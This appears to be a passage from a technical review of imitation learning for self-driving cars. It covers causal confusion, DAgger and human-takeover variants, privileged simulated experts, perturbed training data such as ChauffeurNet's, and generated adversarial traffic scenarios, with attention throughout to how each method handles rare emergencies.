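Randomly hiding inputs during training worked less well in other studies. De Haan and colleagues found that it helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than their own method, and on only one of the three Atari games. Wen and colleagues found that randomly hiding past observations gave poor results on all six robots. They point out that in ChauffeurNet the misleading information sits in one separate input, while in their tasks it was spread over all the past observations. A policy that learns from several camera images is closer to their case, because the images themselves reveal how the car has moved.

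### Is there a hidden cause?

Spencer and colleagues agree that policies repeat their own past actions, and give the example of a car that brakes by mistake at a yellow light and then keeps braking. But they dispute that this has anything to do with causality. A *confounder* is a common cause that makes two things go together, so that observing them gives a different answer from a controlled experiment. De Haan and colleagues name the previous state and action as the confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that both are in the data, so nothing is hidden.

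They argue that this is ordinary covariate shift made worse by feedback, because each action changes the next input. A policy with too little data, or with a network that can't represent the expert, has to make some errors. Relying on its past actions keeps those errors few on the recordings but concentrates them where they do the most damage. They also report repeating experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found poor cloning, and getting reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks.

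The braking example supports both sides. With unlimited data, the logs would contain countless frames in which the driver first brakes, and a flexible network could predict the braking in them only from the view of the road. A real log has too few of these frames to affect training much. The extra hours of data added few new situations, so the rise in inertia failures with more data is weaker evidence against Spencer and colleagues than it seems.

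Spencer and colleagues concede that their argument doesn't cover causes the policy can't observe. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in the dashboard example as such a cause, one that produces both the braking and the light. Whether the hazard is hidden depends on the policy's inputs. A child whom the cameras clearly show is not hidden. But if the driver noticed a child's feet under a parked van and the images are too coarse to show them, the driver's braking is the only trace of the child in the recording. Copying recent motion is then the best way to predict what the driver does next, but it is useless when the policy drives without a human to brake first.

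The two explanations call for different remedies. If the policy has learned to rely on the wrong cause, engineers should find out which inputs the expert responds to and train the policy to ignore the rest. If the problem is covariate shift, the past action is a legitimate input, and Spencer and colleagues say it is often essential for smooth driving. They would treat the problem like any other covariate shift, by collecting more data, reweighting frames or getting corrections from the expert.

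If the policy can't observe what the driver was reacting to, it needs better sensors under either explanation. The two sides differ less in practice than their argument suggests, because both would let the policy act and observe the results.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Another way to find out what matters to drivers is to record where they look. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) collected 71 minutes of human driving in the CARLA simulator and 1,160 minutes of Atari play, with eye tracking. For each frame, they make a map that is bright where the person was looking and fainter where the person looked shortly before and after. During training, an extra penalty pushes the network's activity toward the bright areas. The policy doesn't need eye tracking when it drives.

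The method's reported improvement over plain cloning was 76% larger than the next best method's in CARLA and 179% larger in Atari. These figures compare improvements and are not success rates. If the next best method had added 10 points to the CARLA score, this one would have added about 17.6.

In one respect, gaze seems well suited to evasive maneuvers, because the map includes where the driver is about to look and can mark a pedestrian slightly before the driver's eyes reach her. But if the driver is looking at a phone when the emergency starts, the map marks the wrong place, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted. The penalty also works on regions of an image, so it can directly reduce the network's reliance on a dashboard light but not on a speed reading that the network receives as a number.

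*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes causal confusion as a persistent challenge and lists several other remedies. PrimeNet makes a prediction from a single frame, which can't reveal recent motion, and gives that prediction to a policy that uses several frames. DriveAdapter trains a planner on accurate information about the scene, then adapts the output of the car's perception system to that planner. The paper argues that such methods mainly suppress noise in the planner's inputs, and proposes also using the perception system's output to supervise the planner's predictions.

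Current policies still commonly receive an estimate of the car's own motion, and indirect evidence suggests that they can rely on it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a policy can reach competitive driving scores from the car's motion and navigation information alone. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a policy uses camera images, though this result doesn't measure how much a policy with cameras relies on the car's motion.

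The same paper considers driving models that also process language and can answer questions about a scene. It cites results from the CausalDriveBench benchmark, where a model's accuracy on questions about causes was unrelated to its accuracy in predicting the driver's path. So a model that correctly explains why the car should brake for a pedestrian may still plan a path that doesn't slow down.

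## Can human corrections supply what the logs lack?

Drift and copying both show up when a policy drives by itself and reaches states that the logs don't cover. One remedy is to let the policy drive and have an expert show what it should have done in those states. Ross and colleagues developed this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger corrects errors that a policy makes often, but a policy on the road meets emergencies about as rarely as a human driver does.

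### The algorithm

DAgger needs an expert who can give an action for any state, including states the expert would never have got into. Each round has five steps:

1. Drive under mixed control. At each time step, the expert's action controls the car with probability β, and the policy's action controls it otherwise.
2. Record every state the car visits.
3. Have the expert label each state with the action he would take there, no matter who was driving at the time.
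4. Add these pairs to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

After the last round, engineers test the policies from all the rounds and keep the best one, which may not be the most recent.

In the first round β is normally 1, so the expert does all the driving and the result is an ordinary cloned policy. In later rounds β either shrinks gradually toward zero or drops to zero at once. Ross and colleagues say the immediate drop often works best.

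Lowering β gradually helps when early policies get stuck. Ross and colleagues also trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario stood right against one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger fixed this because the expert labeled those states too. But when β was zero from the second round on, many early recordings showed Mario in the same spot. Halving β each round gave slightly more varied data and a slightly better result, an average of 3,030 units traveled per stage instead of 2,980, where a full stage is about 4,200 to 4,300. A cloned car that stops and never sets off again has a similar problem, and expert labels for those states should help.

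The T²ε bound for cloning is based on errors in states the expert visits, while DAgger's guarantee is based on errors in states the policy itself visits. In each round, the learner picks a policy and then finds out which states it leads to. If the learner trains each new policy on all the data collected so far, its average error over many rounds comes close to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one of these policies must have an error no higher than the average, measured in the states it reached itself. The total penalty for its mistakes then grows in proportion to the length of the drive instead of its square, as long as the expert could quickly recover from any single mistake.

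The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which simple linear predictors can have but neural networks generally don't. It also requires more rounds for longer drives. The guarantee depends on how good the best available policy is, so if the policy's cameras can't show what the expert responds to, its error stays high however many rounds engineers run.

### The racing game

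Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a person as the expert. This appears to be the experiment that Bagnell later used to illustrate drift. The policy steered five times a second, from a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The kart moved at a fixed speed on a track that floats in space. When a bad steering error made it fall off, the game put it back in the middle of the track. Each round of DAgger added one lap of data, about 1,000 images.

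More laps of ordinary driving didn't help plain cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which picks at random among the policies from all rounds, still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

The policy only had to steer, though, and only had to learn one track. Its errors were also harmless, since the kart returned to the track after a fall.

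### Why this is hard in a real car

On a road, the algorithm requires engineers to let a partly trained policy make mistakes in traffic, because human corrections of those mistakes supply the data it learns from. Early policies make the most mistakes.

The labels are also a problem. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) points out that people need feedback from a vehicle to control it well. When β is zero, the expert's steering has no effect on the car. Suppose the car drifts right and she steers 2 degrees left. The car keeps drifting, so she steers 5 degrees left, then 10. The training data would then contain much larger corrections than she would make in a car that responded.

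Sharing control doesn't remove the difficulty. If the car switches between following the expert and following the policy, the steering seems to lag, and people change how they drive to compensate. Pilots in comparable situations overcorrect and can make an aircraft oscillate. Kelly and colleagues add that two drivers who are each stable alone can be unstable when control switches between them.

A human expert must also supply 36,000 labels for each hour of driving at ten decisions per second. Zhang and Cho (2016) note in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that constant labeling soon exhausts the expert, which limits how many rounds are practical.

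### Letting the person take over

In Kelly and colleagues' method, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the policy drives until a human expert judges that it is in an unsafe state. She then takes full control, brings the car back to a safe state, and hands control back. Only the frames she drove go into the training data. Because she feels the car respond while she drives, her actions should be as good as in ordinary driving.

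They tried this with a real car on a two-lane, one-way road, where the policy had to weave between simulated stationary cars about 30 meters apart. One person saw the simulated scene and drove with a second steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver watched the actual surroundings. The policy received distances and speed instead of camera images. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. The table shows the results of the tests in the real car.

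| Method | Collisions | Times off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Judging from the published rates, each policy drove only about a kilometer, so the difference between one collision and none means very little. The six road departures under cloning are harder to attribute to chance. Kelly and colleagues treat these results as a sign that HG-DAgger deserves more testing on real cars. In simulation, where they could test more, it learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds. They suspect this happened because the person's labels got worse as the policy did more of the driving.

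In a footnote, they say their method is unsuitable where the human expert can't quickly recognize and react to an unsafe situation, which limits its use in emergencies. A person has time to do both when a parked car is 30 meters ahead, but may not when a child steps out 15 meters ahead.

### Predicting when to hand over

A car could also predict when it needs help, so that the expert doesn't have to watch for those moments. Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network, the safety policy, to estimate whether the driving policy's steering differs from the expert's by more than a set amount, without asking the expert. When it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those frames are labeled and added to the training data.

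The researchers tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, a racing simulator, on seven training tracks and three test tracks, with 40 other cars present during data collection. The expert was a program that knew the positions and speeds of all the cars. When the safety policy decided when to hand control to the expert, even a plainly cloned policy drove the test tracks without failure. The expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy also drove without failure by itself. Standard DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of added examples.

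Zhang and Cho's safety policy uses a definition of dangerous difference that covers steering but not braking. If a car ahead stops suddenly and the expert would brake in a straight line, the situation counts as safe even if the driving policy carries straight on without braking, because its steering matches the expert's. Drivers in the SHRP 2 near-crashes mostly braked without steering, so this definition would miss most emergencies. A version for real roads would have to compare braking too.

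The expert program could also take over instantly. When Zhang and Cho required the safety policy to predict a problem one second ahead, they saw a similar trend. An attentive person needs roughly one second to respond to something sudden, so that much warning would leave no margin.

Kelly and colleagues measured something similar, which they call doubt, by training several networks on the same data and checking how much the networks disagreed. They used the doubt at the later human takeovers to set a threshold for risky states. In simulation, a policy that started in states below the threshold had about one-twelfth as many collisions per meter as one that started above it.

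Disagreement among the networks is a good sign that a state is unfamiliar, such as a strange angle to the road, but it may not reliably show that an emergency is starting. If all the networks have learned to continue the car's recent motion, they will all predict carrying on toward a pedestrian, and their disagreement will stay low.

### An expert in software

A simulator removes both difficulties with a real car, because crashes are harmless there and a program can label every frame. In *Learning by cheating* (2019), Chen, Zhou and colleagues first trained a "privileged" network to copy about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot in the CARLA simulator. This network received a perfect map of the road, the traffic lights and everyone's position. It then taught a second policy that received only a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command.

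The privileged network can supply an action for any state the camera policy reaches. It can also supply actions for every navigation command at once, so a single image at a junction trains the policy to turn left, turn right and go straight. The table shows how much each ability contributed on routes with several turns in an unfamiliar town and weather.

| How the camera policy learned | Drives completed (%) |
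|---|---|
| From the autopilot's recorded drives | 20 |
| From the privileged network, on recorded drives | 16 |
| The same, with corrections as the policy drove | 64 |
| From its answers for every command, on recorded drives | 96 |
| Both abilities together | 100 |

Corrections raised the score from 16 to 64, which supports DAgger. But supplying answers for every command raised it to 96 without corrections, and corrections then added only 4 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result of direct copying partly to their recorded drives, which lacked the disturbances that earlier cloning methods had used. These routes also had no traffic, and on this benchmark a drive counts as complete even if the car hits something.

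Their results on NoCrash, where a serious collision ends the drive, are more relevant to emergencies. In dense traffic in the unfamiliar town, the camera policy completed 85 to 89% of its drives, depending on the weather, but pedestrian control didn't work in that version of CARLA. In the next version, which had new graphics and pedestrian behavior, the policy completed 39 to 51%. The privileged network, which doesn't use the graphics, completed about 45%, and the built-in autopilot about 60%.

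An expert that fails four in ten drives can't teach a policy to complete those drives. Zhang and Cho noted that the quality of the expert limits the policy in their own method too.

### When the expert sees too much

Simulated experts have improved a great deal since then, but the policies that copy them perform much worse. In *LEAD* (2025, presented at CVPR 2026), Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues trace part of this gap to the information available to the expert. They started from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for CARLA that uses the exact position and motion of every road user.

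Such an expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. The policy receives an image of a truck and the label "brake", so it can't learn the real reason for braking. The expert also knows other cars' exact speeds, so it can pass close to them safely. A policy that copies the close pass has to estimate those speeds from its sensors, and its estimates will sometimes be wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the expert's rules so that the expert acts only on what the policy can observe. The revised expert ignores road users outside the camera's view, brakes for nearby visible hazards without waiting to predict a collision precisely, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across their path. They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from the original expert and the revised one.

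The main measure was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The policy's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on 36 routes of about 2 kilometers each, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on 220 short routes of about 150 meters. Both experts scored 73 on the long routes, so the improvement came from demonstrations that were easier to learn from.

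DAgger's corrections come from the same kind of expert. If the expert labels a frame "brake" because of a child the cameras can't show, more rounds only add labels that the policy can't predict from its camera images. Human experts can create the same problem when they notice something the sensors miss. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human drivers.

With better navigation inputs, more data and more sensors, their best policy scored 62 on the long routes. They think it still trails the expert largely because of cloning itself, including a cloned policy's inability to recover after leaving the route, and they suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step. Earlier versions of the policy steered aggressively toward the next navigation point, which pulled the car back whenever it strayed. After the researchers weakened this tendency, the car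 left its route more often, which supports their explanation because it suggests that the earlier policy had never really learned to recover.

### Learning from takeovers

Companies that test self-driving cars with safety drivers routinely collect data on takeovers. Academic researchers have had little of this data, according to Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), who simulated it in *TakeAD*. A policy drives in CARLA while PDM-Lite runs alongside and takes over for two seconds when it predicts a possible collision or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. The researchers chose the types of scenario where their policy scored worst and collisions were likely.

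The policy first learns from the takeovers by imitation, as in DAgger. It then trains with preference optimization, a technique borrowed from language models. For each takeover frame, the expert's action is labeled as better than the policy's own prediction, and training widens the gap between their probabilities. Cloning only makes the expert's action more likely, while preference optimization also directly penalizes the mistake the policy was about to make. If that mistake is to carry on as before, the penalty counters the habit of copying recent motion.

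Liu and colleagues also gave the policy a second output that sets the brake, throttle and steering directly. They argue that a policy that only plans a path often reacts late to sudden events. When the two outputs differ on braking, the car applies the harder braking.

They report a driving score 12.5% higher than the previous best method on Bench2Drive, the set of short routes that Nguyen and colleagues also used. That figure compares complete systems, and theirs includes the new output, so it doesn't show how much the takeovers alone contributed. A program with perfect information and no reaction delay did the takeovers, and no person took part. At 0.7 g, a full stop takes about 1.6 seconds from 25 miles per hour and about 2.6 seconds from 40, so two seconds is enough only at the lower speed.

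In *Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), real people watched a policy drive in CARLA and took over with a keyboard when it made a mistake. A small network learned from their corrections and then adjusted the original policy's driving. The table shows the results for LMDrive, the strongest of the three policies the researchers tried to improve. A violation score of 1 means no violations.

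| Routes | Corrections | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Without | 27.0 | 46.9 | 0.72 |
| Long | With | 35.6 | 54.8 | 0.65 |
| Shortest | Without | 52.1 | 64.7 | 0.79 |
| Shortest | With | 72.6 | 79.9 | 0.92 |

The driving score also rose for the other two policies. Shi and colleagues report fewer traffic violations, and their short-route results support this. But on the long routes, the violation score got worse for all three policies, possibly partly because the cars got further and so had more chances to commit violations.

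Shi and colleagues' account of the takeovers is more relevant to emergencies than the scores are. The original policy handled most straight driving well, so people had to step in only at junctions and on turns. In one published example, the policy was steering too gently and the person steered about twice as sharply. There were so few takeovers that the researchers flipped and rotated the images to get more examples. Experienced drivers produced only slightly better training data than inexperienced ones, 35.6 against 34.5 on the long routes. The researchers attribute the small difference to the corrections being easy, but an evasive swerve would probably not be easy.

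Their system's way of combining the two sources also seems unsuited to emergencies. It averages the original policy's action with the one learned from people, weighted by the estimated probability that a person would take over. If one source keeps going while the other brakes hard, the car brakes only moderately, which is the same compromise that training with squared error produces.

### Emergencies among the corrections

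Suppose a hazard, such as a child running out from between parked cars, comes up once in 100,000 miles, and each time the policy fails and the safety driver takes over successfully. A million miles of testing then yields ten corrections for that hazard. If the policy also needs help with an ordinary turn or merge once every 100 miles, the same million miles yields 10,000 ordinary corrections, so about one takeover in a thousand involves the hazard.

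As the policy gets better at turns, children running into the road account for a larger share of the takeovers, but these takeovers don't become more frequent. Collecting 1,000 examples would still take 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is 4 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,000 safety drivers. Ordinary logs would contain the same hazard about as often, because human drivers meet it too. Keeping only the corrections saves storage and labeling, but it doesn't reduce the miles needed to collect them.

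DAgger's guarantee doesn't help here either, because it concerns the policy's average error over the states it visits. Emergencies fill so few frames that they barely affect that average or the training loss.

Corrections add data on emergencies that the policy itself causes. If it drives too fast past parked cars, testing will eventually produce a case missing from careful drivers' logs, in which a child runs out in front of a car moving at that speed. Corrections can also prevent such cases, because a safety driver may slow the car beside the parked cars long before any child appears. Slowing early is probably the most useful thing the policy can learn about emergencies from takeovers, though the recorded action is gentle braking rather than an evasive maneuver.

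Full DAgger labeling also yields more useful frames per emergency than a human recording. In a human recording, copying the previous action is wrong only at the first frame of braking. If the policy instead carries on toward a child 15 meters ahead at 25 miles per hour and an expert labels every frame "brake", copying is wrong in about 13 frames before impact. Engineers can collect these frames only where a collision would hurt no one, which in practice means in a simulator. Once a safety driver takes over, the car slows down, and the recording again contains only one such frame.

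The takeover may also come too late to be a good example. A supervisor has to notice the hazard, realize that the car isn't responding, and then act, so she will usually be slower than someone who is driving. Suppose the child is 30 meters ahead and the supervisor brakes after 1.5 seconds. The car has already covered about 17 meters, and braking at 0.7 g stops it about 4 meters short of the child. Someone who had braked at once could have stopped at the same point at about 0.25 g. The takeover gives the policy an example of braking hard at 13 meters, but no example of the better action, which was to start braking gently 17 meters earlier.

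Engineers could include the earlier frames, but those frames record the policy's own actions, so copying them would teach it to carry on. They could relabel those actions as "brake", but they would have to guess when braking should have begun. At 15 meters, a supervisor who needs a full second can't stop in time, so the correction wouldn't provide an example of a successful stop.

Staging hazards makes up for their rarity in the logs. Liu and colleagues could choose scenarios where collisions were likely, and Kelly and colleagues put simulated obstacles in front of a real car. Expert quality is also less of a problem than it was in 2019. On the short CARLA routes, the revised expert in LEAD finished 96.6% of its drives without any infraction. But that expert follows hand-written rules in a simulator, and a policy trained on staged hazards gets corrections only for the ones someone thought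 to stage.

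## Can recoveries and emergencies be made from ordinary driving logs?

Altering existing recordings takes much less work than supervising a car to correct its driving or designing staged hazards. Software can make a car that stayed in the middle of its lane appear to have strayed toward the curb, or make a neighboring car that kept its distance appear to cut in. Researchers call such a change a *perturbation*. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists this kind of altered data as one potential solution to covariate shift, alongside more varied recordings and training on states that the policy itself reaches.

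A perturbation helps only if the policy's inputs look as they would have in the altered situation. The training data must also contain a sensible action for that situation, even though no human driver faced it.

### Shifted images and side cameras

For ALVINN, Pomerleau used geometry to produce both the off-course images and their steering labels. His software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters, and moved nearby parts of the road more than distant ones to keep the perspective correct. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a variant with random shifts of up to 1.25 meters and rotations of up to 6 degrees. The label for each altered image was the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

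Shifting an image doesn't change what the road looks like, so it can't stop a network from relying on the wrong feature. On one poorly defined dirt road, ALVINN learned to steer mainly by a ditch on the right. When the van drove the road in the other direction, the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from one side of the road to the other.

A quarter of a century later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA recorded off-center views instead of computing all of them. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), they mounted three cameras behind a car's windshield. The left camera records roughly what the center camera would see if the car were farther to the left. The trained network needs only the center camera to drive. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes the team's first trial of the idea, with GoPro cameras fixed to the hood of a car by suction cups.

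The side cameras supply only two shifts, so Bojarski and colleagues altered the image from the nearest camera to produce the shifts in between and all rotations. They drew the size of each change at random from a distribution twice as wide as that of the deviations they had measured in human drivers. They labeled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds.

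"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" altered recorded camera images to show what the camera would have seen if the car had drifted off course. Doing this exactly requires the three-dimensional shape of the scene, which wasn't available, so the paper assumed that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and everything above it is infinitely far away. This works for lane markings but distorts anything that stands upright. Suppose the camera is 1.5 meters above the road and a child 1 meter tall stands 15 meters ahead. The method treats the top of her head as a mark on the road 45 meters away. In a simulated 1-meter sideways shift, her feet move by the right amount but her head moves only a third as far, so she appears to lean sideways by two-thirds of her height.

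Bojarski and colleagues report that such distortions didn't cause big problems in training. But their network only steered, and they trained it only on frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. At six seconds per intervention, which they assumed in their simulated tests, that is about one intervention every five minutes. They say the car would slowly drift off the road without the added views, but they don't report a test of the same network without them.

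### Disturbing the driver

An altered image always needs a computed label. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead gets the label from the expert, by adding random noise to the expert's control signal during the demonstration. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course and the expert corrects it, so the recording contains a real recovery labeled with the expert's own action.

The amount of noise matters. With too little, the recordings show nothing new, and with too much, the expert spends the demonstration in states that the policy would never reach. DART sets the amount in four steps:

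1. Record demonstrations with an initial level of noise.
2. Train a policy on them.
3. Measure how the policy's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded states, and give the noise the same pattern, scaled to an estimate of the final policy's error.
4. Record new demonstrations with this noise, add them to the earlier ones, and train again.

If a driving policy's errors were mostly in steering, for example, the noise would mostly disturb the steering.

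Laskey and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the noise. Their bound on the penalty from covariate shift depends on how likely the process that produced the demonstrations would be to produce the policy's own runs. An expert who always acts the same way would never produce the policy's slightly different actions, so the bound is useless unless noise makes those actions possible. The argument assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which they acknowledge may not hold for people. The noise also offers no benefit when the policy can match the expert perfectly and has enough data.

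In simulated walking tasks, DART performed about as well as DAgger. It needed as little as a third of the computing time on the most complex task, a humanoid. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART did 62% better on average than plain cloning.

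None of these tests involved a car. Random steering disturbances would be hazardous on a public road, so a driver could safely accept only small ones there. Small disturbances suit the noise's purpose of imitating the policy's ordinary errors, but they produce only ordinary recoveries, such as steering back after the wheel pulls one degree to the left. They don't create emergencies like a child stepping into the road.

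### How ChauffeurNet alters a recorded drive

Bansal and colleagues avoided distorted camera images by giving their policy top-down pictures instead. Waymo's perception software locates everything around the car, and another program draws it as a set of pictures. Each picture is 400 by 400 pixels and covers an area 80 meters square, with 64 meters visible ahead of the car. Separate pictures show the road map, the traffic lights, the speed limit, the intended route, the car's own outline and past positions, and boxes for other road users over the past second. To show the car half a meter to the side, the software redraws the pictures from the new position without distortion.

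The policy predicts ten future positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a conventional controller turns them into steering and braking. Bansal and colleagues give two sizes for the training set, 30 million examples and 26 million, and equate both with about 60 days of driving. Sixty days at one example every 0.2 seconds would be 25.9 million examples, so the smaller figure is probably more exact. They left out long periods when the car was stationary and highway driving, for which 64 meters of visibility is too short.

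They create a perturbed example as follows:

1. Take a stretch of the recorded path and keep its start and end fixed.
2. Move the midpoint by a random distance of up to 0.5 meters along each axis, and turn the car's heading there by up to π/3 radians (60 degrees) either way.
3. Fit a smooth path through the start, the new midpoint and the end.
4. Discard the path if it bends too sharply for a car to follow.

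The new midpoint is the car's current position, so the label is the second half of the refitted path, which leads back to where the human went. Perturbed examples get one-tenth the weight of real ones in training, because otherwise the policy might learn to imitate the perturbations.

### Losses for collisions

The software deliberately keeps perturbed paths that run into another vehicle or off the road. Bansal and colleagues use them together with a loss that penalizes collisions directly:

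L_collision = (1/WH) · Σₓ Σᵧ B_k(x, y) · Obj_k(x, y)

W and H are the width and height of the picture in pixels, and k is the number of the future time step. B_k(x, y) is the policy's predicted probability that its car will cover pixel (x, y) at that step. Obj_k(x, y) is 1 if another road user covered the pixel in the recording and 0 otherwise. The sum measures how much the car's predicted outline overlaps with other road users. If the outline overlaps a parked car by a strip 0.4 meters wide and 4 meters long, the strip covers 40 pixels, and the loss for that step is 40/160,000, or 0.00025.

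An *on-road loss* works the same way, with pixels outside the road in place of other road users. A *geometry loss* penalizes any part of the car's predicted outline that lies outside a car-wide strip along the target path, whatever its speed.

The collision loss would do little without the perturbations. The recorded drives contain no collisions, so once the policy predicts a path close to the human's, the overlap is zero and the loss has no further effect. Some perturbed paths do collide, so the loss continues to affect training.

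They also create a contradiction. The refitted path is the label even when it runs through a parked car, so the imitation losses pull the policy toward the collision that the collision loss penalizes. Bansal and colleagues' solution is *imitation dropout*. They compute the total loss as

L = w_imit · (sum of the imitation losses) + w_env · (sum of the environment losses)

where the environment losses include the three above and two that train the network to predict the road area and other road users' movements. For a random half of the examples they set w_imit to zero, so only the environment losses count. The geometry loss still favors the refitted path in these examples. If that path runs through a parked car, the policy can keep the geometry and collision losses both at zero only by stopping short.

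### Tests of five versions

To see which of these additions mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained five versions of the policy, M0 to M4, and let each one drive in simulation. All five handled stop signs, red lights and lane following, each tested in 20 scenarios. The table shows the results in two harder situations, each with 20 variations.

| Version | What changed | Passing a parked car | Recovering from an offset |
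|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Plain cloning, with past positions hidden in half of the examples | Collides about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed paths | Collides about half the time | Recovers in the slower half |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | Collides about half the time | Recovers in the slower half |
| M3 | M2 with imitation losses at half weight | Collides about half the time | Always recovers |
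| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | Collides in 10% | Always recovers |

Training on perturbed paths clearly taught the policy to recover. The plain clone failed in every variation, while M1, which differs only in its training examples, recovered whenever it started at a lower speed. But M1 hit the parked car about as often as the clone did. The collision rate fell only in M4, which combined the perturbed paths with environment losses and imitation dropout.

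M4's 10% collision rate is two collisions in 20 variations, which combined four locations with five starting speeds. Bansal and colleagues point out that at the highest speeds there may not have been time to get around the car, so they use the figure to compare versions, not to measure how safe the policy is.

In a third set of 20 variations, the policy approached a slower car from behind on a straight road. Some versions stopped and stayed there. When the speed difference was greatest, most versions couldn't stop in time and hit the car. M3 did better than M4 in these cases. In the two most extreme ones, M4 tried to pass the slow car and clipped the left edge of the road. Bansal and colleagues also list overaggressive behavior in rare situations, such as passing slow vehicles, among the policy's general failures.

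M4 later drove a real car, although M0 had matched recorded human driving more closely. Bansal and colleagues conclude that M4 wasn't yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. They expect that rare and highly interactive situations will need thorough exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

### Why a refitted path doesn't teach evasion

A refitted path ends on the path the human driver took. If a pedestrian stayed on the sidewalk in the original recording, she also stays there in the altered one, so the example shows a recovery but contains nothing to evade.

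Emergency swerves can also take much more sideways acceleration than recoveries. Moving half a meter sideways in two seconds takes at least 0.05 g. A car traveling at 25 miles per hour that has to move 2 meters sideways before it reaches a child 15 meters ahead needs at least 0.45 g, even if it starts to swerve at once. A policy could learn thousands of refitted paths without seeing a swerve that hard.

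ChauffeurNet's collision loss helps the policy learn somewhat more than recovery, as M4's results with the parked car show. But a parked car visible from a distance requires only a gentle detour, and the loss has gaps that would matter more in an emergency. It is zero as long as the outlines don't overlap, so passing 20 centimeters from a cyclist brings almost no penalty. It measures the area of overlap and not the speed of impact, so a scrape at 5 miles per hour can be penalized as much as one at 40. It also takes other road users' positions from the recording, so they don't react to what the altered car does.

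### Changing what other vehicles do

Turning an ordinary recording into an emergency requires changing how other road users move. *KING* (2022) does this with a simple motion model that calculates a car's next position from its steering and acceleration. Software can use the model to calculate how a small change in another car's steering would affect its distance from the car under test. It then adjusts the other car's movements step by step until the two collide.

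*KING* found that cloned policies were "surprisingly brittle" to minor changes in other vehicles' behavior, even when given a perfect top-down map of the scene. Adding its generated scenarios to the training data made the policies significantly better at avoiding collisions. This is the most direct evidence here that generated conflicts can teach a cloned policy something about avoiding other road users.

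A search that only tries to cause collisions tends to produce absurd driving. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces how methods have dealt with this. AdvSim, an early example, optimized the other vehicles' behavior to make a planner fail, sometimes with unrealistic results. STRIVE restricted the search to movements that are plausible under a model trained on real traffic. SafeSim used a diffusion model whose simulated vehicles also react to the car under test.

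Pal and colleagues also use a diffusion model, which they trained on nuPlan, a collection of 1,500 hours of human driving. They steer it with an *energy*, a number that is low when a path is dangerous in the intended way. In principle, the steered model produces a path x with a probability proportional to

q(x) · e^(−β·E(x))

where q(x) is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, E(x) is its energy, and β sets how strongly danger counts. Suppose the model considers a cut-in 1,000 times less likely than staying in the lane. If β is 1 and the cut-in's energy is about 7 lower, the two become equally likely. A larger β would produce more cut-ins, but also more that no real driver would attempt. For a cut-in, the energy is the average squared distance between the other car and the center of the lane in which the policy is driving. Other energies make the car ahead slow down or bring two vehicles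 together at an intersection.

Two learned planners were tested on 25 scenes, mostly on fast roads, in which another car was steered to cut in and brake. At-fault collisions rose from 4% of scenes without the steered car to 23% for one planner and 26% for the other, or from about one scene to about six. The planner that scored higher in normal traffic dropped further, from 84.7 to 54.0, while the other dropped from 80.5 to 67.3.

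In the cut-in and braking scenes, both planners relied on braking and neither tried to steer around the hazard. Human drivers also respond to most near-crashes by braking. Both planners did badly at intersections, where braking alone couldn't prevent a collision. Pal and colleagues used the scenes only for testing, so the results don't show whether training on such scenes would produce a swerve. They selected the 25 scenes by hand, using criteria fixed in advance, and say they can't fully rule out unintended bias.

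### Are the manufactured conflicts realistic?

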